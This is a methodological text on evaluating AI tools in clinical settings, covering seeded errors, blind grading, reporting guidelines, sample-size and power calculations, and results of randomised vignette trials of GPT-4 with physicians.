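A random sample of real cases shows how the tool performs in ordinary work but contains few dangerous errors. If 2% of summaries contain a dangerous error and 40 doctors each read 25 summaries, only 20 of the 1,000 readings involve such an error. Raising the share to 20% increases this to 200 readings with the same number of doctors.

Such over-sampling changes the mix of cases, which researchers can correct by giving each type of case the weight it has in practice. It can also change how carefully people read, which weighting does not correct. In laboratory experiments on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Doctors who find a mistake in every fifth summary will probably read the next one more suspiciously than they would on an ordinary shift.

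Doctors would be right to be more suspicious of an odd phrase when errors are more common. Such a phrase might, for example, multiply the odds of a dangerous error by five. When 2% of summaries contain such an error, the odds rise from 1:49 to 5:49, a probability of about 9%. When 20% do, they rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. A busy doctor might let the phrase pass in everyday work but open the full record during a study with the higher error rate. The study would then overstate how often doctors catch errors.

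The team can measure this effect by also randomising how common errors are. One group might see an error in one of 20 summaries and another group in six of 20. If doctors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the detection rate from the group with frequent errors is too high, and the rate in practice may be even lower than in the group with rare errors. The drawback is that each doctor in the group with rare errors provides little data.

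The errors in the study should preferably be ones the tool made. Seeded errors, which researchers insert, are cheaper and can test a particular danger, such as a wrong dose, but they may be easier or harder to notice than the tool's own. If 2% of summaries contain an error, clinicians would have to check about 1,500 summaries to collect 30 of the tool's errors, which may be too expensive. Using a mixture would let the team see whether doctors catch both types equally often.

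No set of cases covers every use of a tool. An interviewee who worked on misuse risks pointed out that finding no effect on one route to a goal does not rule out an effect on other routes. Likewise, good results with admission summaries would not justify using the same tool to write discharge letters.

### Outcomes and blind grading

The share of correct decisions is easy to explain but gives a needless check the same weight as a missed allergy. A harm-weighted score can count each missed dangerous error as w needless checks. Clinicians should agree on w before the study, because a team that sees the data first can pick the value that favours its product. Reporting the result for a range of values also lets readers who disagree with the chosen value use the study.

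Hospitals care about doctors' time because they pay for it, but a doctor can save time by not checking anything. Studies should therefore always report time savings alongside error rates. Time savings can also be hard to measure. Some developers in METR's study worked on another task while an AI system was running, and then could not easily say how long either task had taken.

Confidence helps to show whether doctors know when to be careful, but the confidence-weighted accuracy in the physician experiment rewarded people for always claiming to be certain. A better method asks for the probability c that the decision is right. The penalty is (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong. For someone who is actually right with probability p, the average penalty is

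p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The Brier score penalises a doctor's stated confidence by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the doctor is right and 0 if wrong. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the doctor's actual chance of being right, so reporting confidence honestly is the best strategy. A doctor who is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%.

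The team should choose one of these measures as its primary outcome in advance. In the physician experiment, choosing the outcome after seeing the results could have made either aid look good.

If people grade the answers, they should not know which group produced them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and using graders with no other role in the study. Graders may still be able to guess the group if free text sounds machine-written. The hospital could avoid this by having every doctor enter diagnoses, drugs and doses on the same form. Asking the graders to guess each answer's group would show how well the blinding worked.

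### Training, expectations and model updates

The most useful amount of training is what the hospital would provide in practice. Participants with no training may do badly only because they don't know how to use the tool, while those given a full day of expert coaching may do better than the hospital's staff ever will. If only the tool group is trained, the training itself may improve their work, for instance by reminding doctors to check doses. To account for this, the control group can receive a session of the same length on the same clinical task, without the tool. Alternatively, the researchers can evaluate the tool and training as one package and say so in their conclusions.

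Participants usually know that they are using AI, and their expectations can affect how they work. Enthusiasts may put in more effort, while people who trust AI too much may check less. These expectancy effects make it harder to isolate the model's quality, but they also occur in real use. Paskov and colleagues found only partial remedies, such as keeping graders and analysts unaware of group assignments. Summaries allow a better test of these effects than chatbots do, because participants don't have to converse with a summary. Researchers could randomise whether a doctor or the tool wrote each summary and, independently, which of the two is named as its author. They could then estimate the effects of the text and the label separately, although half the participants would see a false label.

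A model can change without notice during a study. One interviewee, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If both groups take part over the same months, the comparison is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. A tool that improved decisions by eight points before an update and two points after it would show an average gain of about five, which is not accurate for either version. Running the tool group in spring and the control group in autumn is much worse, because nobody can then separate the effect of the tool from everything else that changed.

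When a study uses prepared cases, the team can keep the output constant by generating every summary once and showing all participants the stored text. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so they can't be stored in advance, and researchers need the provider to guarantee a fixed version of the model. If they can't get that guarantee, they can at least send the model the same test questions every week and look for changes.

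### Seeded errors and withheld tools

A seeded error deceives participants, and an undetected one could leave a doctor with a false belief about a drug. *Principles and Guidelines* says that a study involving deception needs an ethics board's approval and a debriefing in which researchers disclose what they concealed from participants. For seeded errors, the debriefing should show each doctor every false statement with its correction.

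Planted mistakes make consent more difficult. Telling doctors that six of the 20 summaries contain mistakes would turn the study into a proofreading test, but telling them nothing may leave them feeling tricked. A reasonable compromise is to say that any summary may contain mistakes, as in everyday use, and that the researchers will explain the details afterwards. Doctors also need to know that their employer will not see individual results, because a record of missed mistakes could damage their careers. Planted mistakes belong in simulated cases, because a missed one in live care could injure a patient who never agreed to take part.

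Withholding a tool from the control group raises a strong fairness objection only if researchers already know that the tool does more good than harm, in which case they have little need for a trial. STOP's tailored letters looked promising, but the smokers who got the fixed letter did at least as well. In live care, patients in the tool group also bear a risk, because an untested summary may mislead their doctor.

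*Principles and Guidelines* recommends offering the control group access to the AI after the study. That is fair compensation for doctors in a simulation, but in a trial with real patients it does little for someone whose treatment has already ended. So the team running such a trial also needs to appoint independent people to monitor the results and to set rules in advance for stopping if one group is clearly coming to harm.

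### Preregistration and reporting

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should state the primary outcome, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the analysis. Researchers may still depart from the plan for good reasons, but readers can see that they did. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends listing in advance the ways the tool might fail, such as doctors ignoring it or copying its mistakes, and how the team would detect each one.

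Reporting guidelines cover what the final paper should contain. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) published the current general checklist for randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which has 30 items and a new section on open science. For AI there is an older supplement, CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) presented in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Its 14 items cover, among other things:

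- the version of the system, and any change during the trial
- how the trial obtained the system's input and handled poor-quality input
- the skills and training that users needed
- how the output affected decisions
- an analysis of the system's errors, or a reason for not doing one
- whether others can get access to the system

A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocol a team writes before the trial. DECIDE-AI covers earlier, smaller studies of decision support in live care. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, describes DECIDE-AI as focusing mainly on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

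Few teams follow the AI guidelines closely. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of LLMs. Only 23% fully reported the system's version, 34% the interaction between user and system, and 36% an analysis of errors. An earlier review, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements. The difference is partly due to scoring, because Ko and colleagues counted an item as reported only if the report covered every question about it. With partial credit, the figure for user interaction rises from 34% to 69%. Reporting of the version was weak in both reviews.

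The gaps in reporting are also partly due to the CONSORT-AI checklist. None of the 72 reports to which its item on poor-quality input applied fully described how the trial handled such input. Liu and colleagues had in mind inputs such as scans, which a technician can reject if they are blurred, but the input to a chatbot is whatever the user types. The checklist also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, and only 27% of the reports included it. Ko and colleagues call for a version of the guideline written for generative AI. Until one exists, teams should publish the prompt and settings as well as the checklist items.

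### The objection that results go out of date

New models can come out faster than researchers can complete a trial. By the time Bean and colleagues' results appeared, newer models had replaced all three they tested. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on the latest model, but to repeat a trial they would have to recruit new participants. A hospital may reasonably question whether to wait for a trial's results if it will no longer be able to buy the product tested.

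Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed fixing the model version so that everyone knows what the trial tested. This helps most if the hospital can keep using that version, because the results don't show how its successor will perform. They also proposed shared libraries of tasks, which would make the next trial quicker to prepare and easier to compare with the last one. Part of any library should stay private, because developers may train new models on public tasks. One interviewee suggested piloting studies with AI agents as participants. Such pilots can reveal unclear instructions cheaply, but Bean and colleagues' simulated patients poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

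Phased rollouts produce evidence while people are using the tool. Many organisations already introduce software a few departments at a time. If a hospital randomises the order, the wards still waiting serve as a control group at little extra cost. But once every ward has the tool, no control group remains. The method also cannot protect the first patients from a dangerous tool, so it should come after a study with prepared cases.

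Findings about users may hold for longer than findings about a model. For example, a physician who cannot read Chinese will still be unable to judge highlighted Chinese words next year. But people's habits change. Within months, METR's developers became less willing to work without AI, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected growing familiarity with LLMs to affect performance.

A hospital can use an old trial to help judge a new model if it separates the tool's error rate from the doctors' miss rate, the share of errors they fail to catch. If the old model made dangerous errors in 2% of summaries and doctors missed 40% of them, 0.8% of summaries misled a doctor. An audit, which takes weeks, might find such errors in 0.5% of the new model's summaries. With the same miss rate, only 0.2% of summaries would mislead a doctor. The miss rate may well rise, because the remaining errors are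 rarer and perhaps more plausible. But even if doctors missed all of them, 0.5% of summaries would mislead a doctor, which is still below 0.8%, so the new model would be safer in this respect as long as its errors are no more serious. If the audit found errors in 1% of summaries, the hospital would need a new test with doctors, because the new model would be worse if they missed more than 80% of its errors.

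### A design for a hospital summarisation tool

For the summarisation tool, the choices could fit on one page.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy the tool for doctors who admit patients to the wards |
| Participants | Junior and senior doctors who currently admit patients, from several hospitals; medical students only test the instructions |
| Cases | 20 altered real records, each containing one fact that should change the treatment, such as an allergy |
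| Assignment | By doctor, within blocks of similar seniority and experience with AI |
| Control group | The same records and screen, with the summary panel empty; doctors may use the search tools they normally have, and the software records which |
| Tool group with frequent errors | Stored summaries from one version; six of the 20 get the important fact wrong |
| Tool group with rare errors | The same summaries, with all but one of the six corrected; which one stays wrong varies at random between doctors |
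| Training | The 20-minute session the hospital would give all staff; the control group spends 20 minutes on the record system |
| Primary outcome | Share of cases in which the doctor orders an unsafe treatment |
| Other outcomes | Minutes per case, needless checks, and confidence as a probability |
| Grading | Doctors enter their orders in a standard form; two specialists grade them without knowing the group, and a third settles disagreements |
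| Ethics | Consent says that summaries may contain mistakes; a debriefing corrects each one; employers see no individual results |
| Registration | Plan, outcome and largest acceptable increase in unsafe treatments published before the first session |
| If the result is good | Rollout to wards in random order, with a new audit for each model version |

The tool groups contain more errors than real work does, so the hospital cannot use their average directly. It also needs a separate audit to show how often the tool gets an important fact wrong. With invented results, the audit might give 2%, and doctors might order an unsafe treatment in 40% of cases when the summary is wrong and 3% when it is right. The hospital should use the figure from the group with rare errors for the 40%, because that group is closer to everyday conditions. The expected rate of unsafe treatment with the tool is then

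0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 3% ≈ 3.7%

If doctors without summaries order an unsafe treatment in 5% of cases because they overlook facts in long records, the tool makes care safer overall, even though its errors mislead doctors 40% of the time. If the audit instead finds errors in 8% of summaries, the expected rate of unsafe orders with the tool is about 6%, and the hospital should not buy the tool.

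## Sample size and statistical analysis

The hospital's plan for testing its summarisation tool doesn't say how many doctors to recruit. The number needed depends on how much information each extra decision adds, which is usually less than it seems. In Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, for example, 65 physicians each judged 28 translations per round, or 1,820 decisions. These decisions are not independent. A cautious physician withholds most translations, so anyone who has seen her first 20 decisions can partly predict the other eight. Decisions about the same sentence are also alike, because nearly everyone withholds a translation with an obviously garbled drug name.

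A test that treats every decision as independent underestimates the margin of error. Some researchers still count responses rather than participants as their sample size. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* gives its target sample size as 1,080 responses, but these came from 36 Nigerian health workers, who each answered the same 15 questions twice.

### A model with doctors and cases

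A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of dependence. It combines fixed effects, which are the averages that researchers want to estimate, with random effects, which describe how individual doctors and cases differ from those averages. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that doctor j makes the right decision on case i, a suitable model for the hospital is

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + sⱼ + wᵢ + vᵢxⱼ

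The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right decision, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

- β₀, the log odds for an average doctor on an average case without the tool
- β₁, the average effect of the tool (xⱼ is 1 for doctors who have it and 0 for the others)
- sⱼ, how much better or worse doctor j is than average
- wᵢ, how much easier or harder case i is than average
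- vᵢ, how much more or less the tool helps on case i than on average

Suppose β₀ is 0.85, which means that an average doctor gets 70% of average cases right, and β₁ is 0.5. A slightly weak doctor (s = −0.4) with a hard case (w = −1.0) then has log odds of −0.55 of being right without the tool, which is a 37% chance. If the tool is especially useful for this case (v = 0.3), the log odds with the tool rise to 0.25, which is a 56% chance.

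The model treats s, w and v as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies, so the conclusions apply to similar doctors and cases outside the study. If each doctor worked both with and without the tool, the model would also need a term for how much the tool helps that particular doctor, as in the equation in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*.

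A simpler calculation in percentage points shows how these sources of variation affect the result. With n doctors in each group, the variance of the measured effect is roughly

V(case)/number of cases + 2 × V(doctor)/n + 2 × V(rest)/(n × cases per doctor)

The table uses invented standard deviations of 20 points for the tool's effect across cases, 10 points for doctors' skill, and 40 points for everything else. It also assumes that doctors make about 70% of decisions correctly and that both groups read each case equally often.

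| Doctors per group | Cases | 95% margin if decisions were independent | Actual 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The same 20 for everyone | ±6.4 points | ±12.1 points |
| 20 | 20 each, from a pool of 80 | ±6.4 points | ±9.4 points |
| 80 | The same 20 for everyone | ±3.2 points | ±9.7 points |
| 80 | 20 each, from a pool of 80 | ±3.2 points | ±6.0 points |

Preparing 60 more cases improves the smallest study about as much as recruiting 120 more doctors. If all the doctors read the same 20 cases, the margin of error can't fall below about ±8.8 points, however many doctors take part. The hospital should therefore prepare more than the 20 cases in its plan, even if each doctor still reads only 20.

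Models of this kind are now common, but researchers often leave out v, the variation in the effect between items. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) compares four kinds of AI support using models with random terms for participants and items, but describes no term for this variation. If the effect does vary between items, the margins of error are too small. Variation between items is also hard to estimate in small studies. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), where people classified news articles with AI help, the estimated variance between articles was exactly zero. The study had only 372 decisions on 60 articles, or about six per article, so this is weak evidence that the articles were alike.

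### Treating the cases as fixed

The psychologist Herbert Clark argued for random items in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Psychologists of language tested claims about, say, nouns and verbs on a few dozen words, then analysed the results as if those were the only words in the language. Their tests accounted for variation between participants but not between words. A difference between two word lists could therefore be statistically significant just because one list happened to contain easier words.

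Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations of tests that allowed for only one source of variation. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Before mixed-effects software was available, researchers could follow Clark's advice and run one test on participants' averages (F₁) and another on items' averages (F₂), and then combine them:

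min F′ = (F₁ × F₂)/(F₁ + F₂)

For instance, F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 5 would each be significant in a study the size of the physician experiment, but the resulting min F′ of 3.1 would not be. Forster and Dickinson also found that the min F′ test is too cautious when items hardly differ.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected to how people applied Clark's argument. According to Schuurman's (2011) slides summarising the objection, the bias is much smaller if researchers match the items or rotate them between conditions, and a test on participants' averages is then enough. In the hospital's study, every case appears in both groups, so hard cases lower both scores equally and w largely cancels out. However, this doesn't remove v. If the tool happens to summarise these 20 records unusually well, the result will still be too optimistic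 for the next 20.

Mehandru and colleagues compared physicians' averages. This treats the 28 sentences as fixed, so the p-values apply to other physicians but not to other sentences.

### Patients of the same clinician

In live care, two clinicians rarely see the same patient, so the main problem is dependence between patients of the same clinician. When researchers assign the tool by clinician, they can estimate how much information they lose with the design effect:

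design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per clinician, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. Suppose 50 clinicians see 90 patients each and ρ is 0.01. Even with this small correlation, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so the 4,500 cases contain only as much information as 4,500/1.89, or about 2,380, independent cases, a reduction of almost half.

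Doubling the number of patients per clinician would raise the effective sample only to about 3,230, while doubling the number of clinicians would raise it to about 4,760. With ρ at 0.01, a clinician can never contribute more than 100 effective cases, however many patients she sees. If ρ were 0.05, the original 4,500 cases would amount to only about 830 effective cases. Researchers seldom know ρ in advance, so they should calculate the sample size for several values of ρ and publish the value they observe.

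### Why rare harm is hard to measure

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. If a tool halves the rate of harm from 2% to 1%, this gives about 2,300 per group. Although that sounds like a lot of data, the comparison is really between about 46 harmful events and 23. A group of 50 clinicians with 90 patients each, which is worth 2,380 independent cases, would be only just big enough.

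Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, planned a trial in Kenyan clinics to detect the same fall from 2% to 1%. Assuming a design effect of 1.5 and a 10% loss to follow-up, they aimed for 9,000 patient visits. Hospitalisation and death are rarer, and detecting modest differences in them would have required over 100,000 patients. The formula gives a similar total, since detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% takes about 55,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering.

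A study that finds no harmful events in 300 independent cases cannot rule out a true rate of about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a hospital that uses the tool 50,000 times a year would have about 500 harmful events annually.

Prepared cases avoid part of this problem. A study needs only about 80 readings per group to detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of wrong summaries that mislead a doctor, before allowing for doctors who read several cases and cases read by several doctors. The hospital already plans to run the audit needed to convert this share into a rate for everyday work.

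### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

A non-significant result can mean that two conditions are equally safe or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The confidence interval is more informative. To show that a tool is acceptably safe, researchers check that the whole interval lies below a non-inferiority margin, which in this case is the largest increase in harm they would accept. Here are four invented results for the hospital, with a margin of one percentage point.

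| Change in unsafe treatment orders with the tool (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 points (−2.0 to +2.0) | No | Not shown |
| +0.1 points (−0.5 to +0.7) | No | Yes |
| +0.6 points (+0.3 to +0.9) | Yes, worse | Yes |
| −1.5 points (−2.8 to −0.2) | Yes, better | Yes |

The first study found the same rate of unsafe orders in both groups, but it can't rule out two extra per 100 cases. In the third study, the tool is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin the hospital had said it would tolerate. To show equivalence, the interval must lie within that margin in both directions, so that the tool is neither much worse nor much better.

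Choosing the margin is a clinical decision. If 5% of orders are unsafe without the tool, a margin of one percentage point allows one-fifth more unsafe orders, and a margin of two points allows two-fifths more. Cost can influence the choice because a wider margin requires fewer cases. With a 5% rate in both groups, 80% power requires about 7,500 independent cases per group for a one-point margin, but only 1,900 for a two-point margin. Clinicians should therefore agree on the margin before anyone calculates the budget.

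Carelessness usually makes a tool's benefit harder to detect, but in a non-inferiority study it can also make a bad tool look acceptable. If control doctors secretly use the tool, or graders mark at random, the groups' results become more alike. It helps to repeat the analysis with only those who followed the rules, and to be wary if the two results differ.

Reports of even well-run trials can present a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and the abstract of the paper by Agweyu and colleagues both describe the Kenyan tool as safe. In their discussion, however, Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the lack of a difference as equivalent safety, because they had set no non-inferiority margin and the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

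### Several outcomes and subgroups

If a tool has no effect and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method limits the chance of a false positive to the same level but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but all three are significant under Holm's.

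*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends stating in the preregistration which tests will be grouped together when adjusting p-values for multiple testing. Agweyu and colleagues did not adjust the p-values for their many secondary outcomes, so a single significant result among them is only a lead for further research.

The hospital, by contrast, will buy the tool only if doctors are faster and no less safe with it. Requiring both results doesn't increase the risk of a false positive, so no correction for multiple testing is necessary, but it reduces power. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 64%.

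Comparing a tool's effect between subgroups takes far more data than most studies have. The margin of error for the difference between its effects on junior and senior doctors is twice as wide as for the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many participants. The same applies to comparing students with qualified doctors. Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many participants as detecting the overall effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a 2018 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman that has this figure in its title.

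Testing each subgroup separately does not solve this problem. A tool might improve juniors' decisions by ten points and seniors' by six, each with a standard error of four. The first result is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is four points with a standard error of nearly six, so it is not significant.

### Ratings on a scale

Many studies ask people to rate quality or confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings are ordinal, which means a 4 is better than a 3 but the steps between ratings may not be equal. Moving from "dangerous" to "poor" may matter much more than moving from "good" to "excellent". *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging such ratings can reverse people's true preference between two systems. It also cites a review in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

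An ordered probit model avoids this assumption. In this model, raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and give a higher rating each time quality passes a threshold. The model estimates the thresholds, so the steps between ratings can differ in size. For example, if perceived quality has a standard normal distribution and a four-point scale has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 make up 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of the total. If a better system raises perceived quality by 0.5, the shares become 7%, 24%, 38% and 31%. Researchers can add random terms for raters and items, as in the model for yes/no decisions.

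In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) used existing ratings to estimate realistic amounts of variation, then simulated experiments comparing two systems. An ordinal model detected real differences more often than a model that assumed equal steps between ratings, and it did about as well with 50 items as the other model did with 100. The advantage may be smaller on real data, because the simulated ratings were generated by an ordinal model. Even so, switching to an ordinal model is free and can avoid the expense of having physicians rate another 50 texts.

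### How much power studies have

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) reviewed 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a large 2019 language-processing conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. Card and colleagues simulated experiments of this size, using the variation between raters and items in several large datasets. With the high variation found in most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if one system was better by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more raters per item even when variation was low.

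Low power also makes significant results misleading. In one example, 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A study with 25 people detects this preference only about 30% of the time. A result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) choose B, so every significant result in B's favour exaggerates the preference. If researchers publish only significant results, many published effects will be inflated.

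*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. A comparison needs about 2.63/δ² votes for 90% power, where δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%. Detecting a 55% preference therefore takes about 1,050 votes. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6% were within ten points of an even split. Lee concludes that inconclusive comparisons often reflect too few votes rather than equally good models. The formula assumes independent votes, so the real requirement may be higher.

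Experts are harder to recruit than website visitors. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which concerns the meaning of legal sentences, used five expert evaluators and had a power of 0.33 for its comparison of the two best metrics. It reports this figure in answer to a question from *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a standard form for describing such studies. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, a randomised trial at a Swiss public health institute, researchers wanted at least 36 people per group. They invited 338 people, but only 31 took part. With the 30 who submitted their work, the power to detect the planned difference was about 40% instead of 80%.

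Other studies assume an optimistic effect size. *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* reports a trial planned around an effect of 0.82 standard deviations from a pilot, which required at least 24 participants per group. If the true effect were half as large, the power would be only about 40%. Small pilots give very uncertain estimates. In Lee's example, 56% of 50 pilot votes went to one model, and his formula gives a sample size of 731 votes for the full study. But the pilot's margin of error is about 14 points, so the true preference could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would change the decision.

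For complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The hospital would choose an effect size and plausible variation between doctors and cases, generate thousands of artificial datasets, analyse each with the planned model, and count how often the result is significant in the right direction. Repeating this with different numbers of doctors and cases shows which combinations give enough power within the hospital's budget. The assumed variation should come from real doctors, because LLM answers vary much less than people's, and using them would make too small a sample look sufficient, as *A validity-guided workflow* warns.

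LLMs may be more useful for supplementing a limited number of expert ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an LLM rate every output and experts rate only some. Researchers use the experts' ratings to correct the LLM's, and calculate how many of each they need for the desired power. They can assign more experts to the kinds of output on which the LLM predicts expert ratings poorly. In the simplest version, if the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, 100 expert ratings can give as much precision as up to about 280 without the LLM. The method can make an audit of summaries cheaper, but it can't replace the doctors in an experiment that measures their decisions.

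## Trials with physicians on written cases

A vignette is a written case that researchers prepare for a study, with a scoring guide (a rubric) agreed beforehand. In one vignette from a trial of GPT-4, a 72-year-old develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder removal. Physicians must say which tests they would order, whether they would give a blood thinner and how they would monitor the patient after discharge. A good sample answer earned 21 of the rubric's 23 points, and a poor one earned 8.

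In a vignette trial, researchers randomly assign physicians to work through written cases with or without an AI system, and other physicians grade the answers blind. All participants see the same cases, a session takes about an hour, and mistakes can't harm patients. Most of the trials below used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The results show how physicians performed with models from 2023 to 2025, and provide little evidence of what current models can do.

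### GPT-4 for diagnosis

In the best-known of these trials, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 physicians in general specialties through three US academic medical centres. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training.

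For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded every answer independently and discussed it if their scores differed by more than 10%.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% interval −4 to 8). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this interval allows for both some benefit and some disadvantage. The trial team had planned to detect a difference of eight points, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

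The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 directly, three times each, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the estimate rests on only 18 answers.

Goh and colleagues suggest that training in how to prompt the model might have helped the physicians. Barone and colleagues describe a later analysis of physicians' chat logs that gives this suggestion little support. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some wrote their own summary and others typed short searches, but no approach was associated with higher scores.

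### GPT-4 for treatment decisions

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial by the same group, on decisions about testing and treatment, which often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lump in a lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a limited life expectancy. A panel of five experts therefore wrote each rubric to give points for every answer they considered reasonable.

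The 92 physicians, 46 in each group, worked on five cases. They received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the others 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case than the other group, which averaged 11.5 minutes. The rubrics covered far more than anyone would normally write, so the low percentages do not mean that most physicians failed.

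The rubrics gave credit for good answers but did not deduct points for bad ones. A physician who lists four sensible steps gets the same score as one who lists those four and adds a dangerous fifth. This favours long answers, and chatbots make it easy to write more. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the difference fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may remove some of the model's real benefit, since one way it could help is by reminding physicians of things they would have forgotten to mention.

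A separate rating of harm partly fills this gap. One reviewer, who did not know which group each response came from, judged that 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it could cause severe harm. The share with a high likelihood of harm was 4.2% with GPT-4 and 2.9% without. These figures do not suggest a large increase in harm, but they come from a single reviewer's ratings in an exploratory analysis.

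The small number of cases is a more serious weakness. As described, the statistical model had no term for variation in GPT-4's benefit between cases. If that variation had a standard deviation of about six points or more, the interval for its benefit on new cases would include zero. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 raised scores on these five cases, but weaker evidence that it would raise them on other cases.

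Only the second trial found a significant benefit, but the two trials' estimates differ by just 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about seven. Chance could explain why only one result was significant. So could the second trial's different tasks and rubrics, or the basic instruction it gave physicians in using the model.

### Who goes first

In the first trial, physicians had a chat window and decided what to ask. Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and rubric to test a more structured setup in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They wrote a long system prompt that made GPT-4 analyse each case, then produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and commented on both.

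The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the model's analysis before or after giving their own. The 27 who saw it first averaged 85%. The 43 who saw it afterwards averaged 75% on their initial answers and 82% after revising them. The two orders differed by 3 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial does not show which order is better.

No group worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so the rise to 82%, like the gains in the translation experiment, includes any benefit of looking at the case again. Comparing 85% with 75% is better because physicians were randomly assigned to the two groups. But the second-opinion physicians knew they would get help and could change their answers, so they may have put less effort into their first attempt.

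These percentages also depend on the rubric, in which only four of the 19 points are for the final diagnosis and the next steps. A physician could lose all four and still score 79%, more than the average physician without AI. On those four points, the second opinion raised scores by 14.9 percentage points (6.0 to 23), twice the gain on the whole rubric. Scores on these points rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. If GPT-4 had mainly improved final diagnoses in the 2024 trial, the total score would barely have changed.

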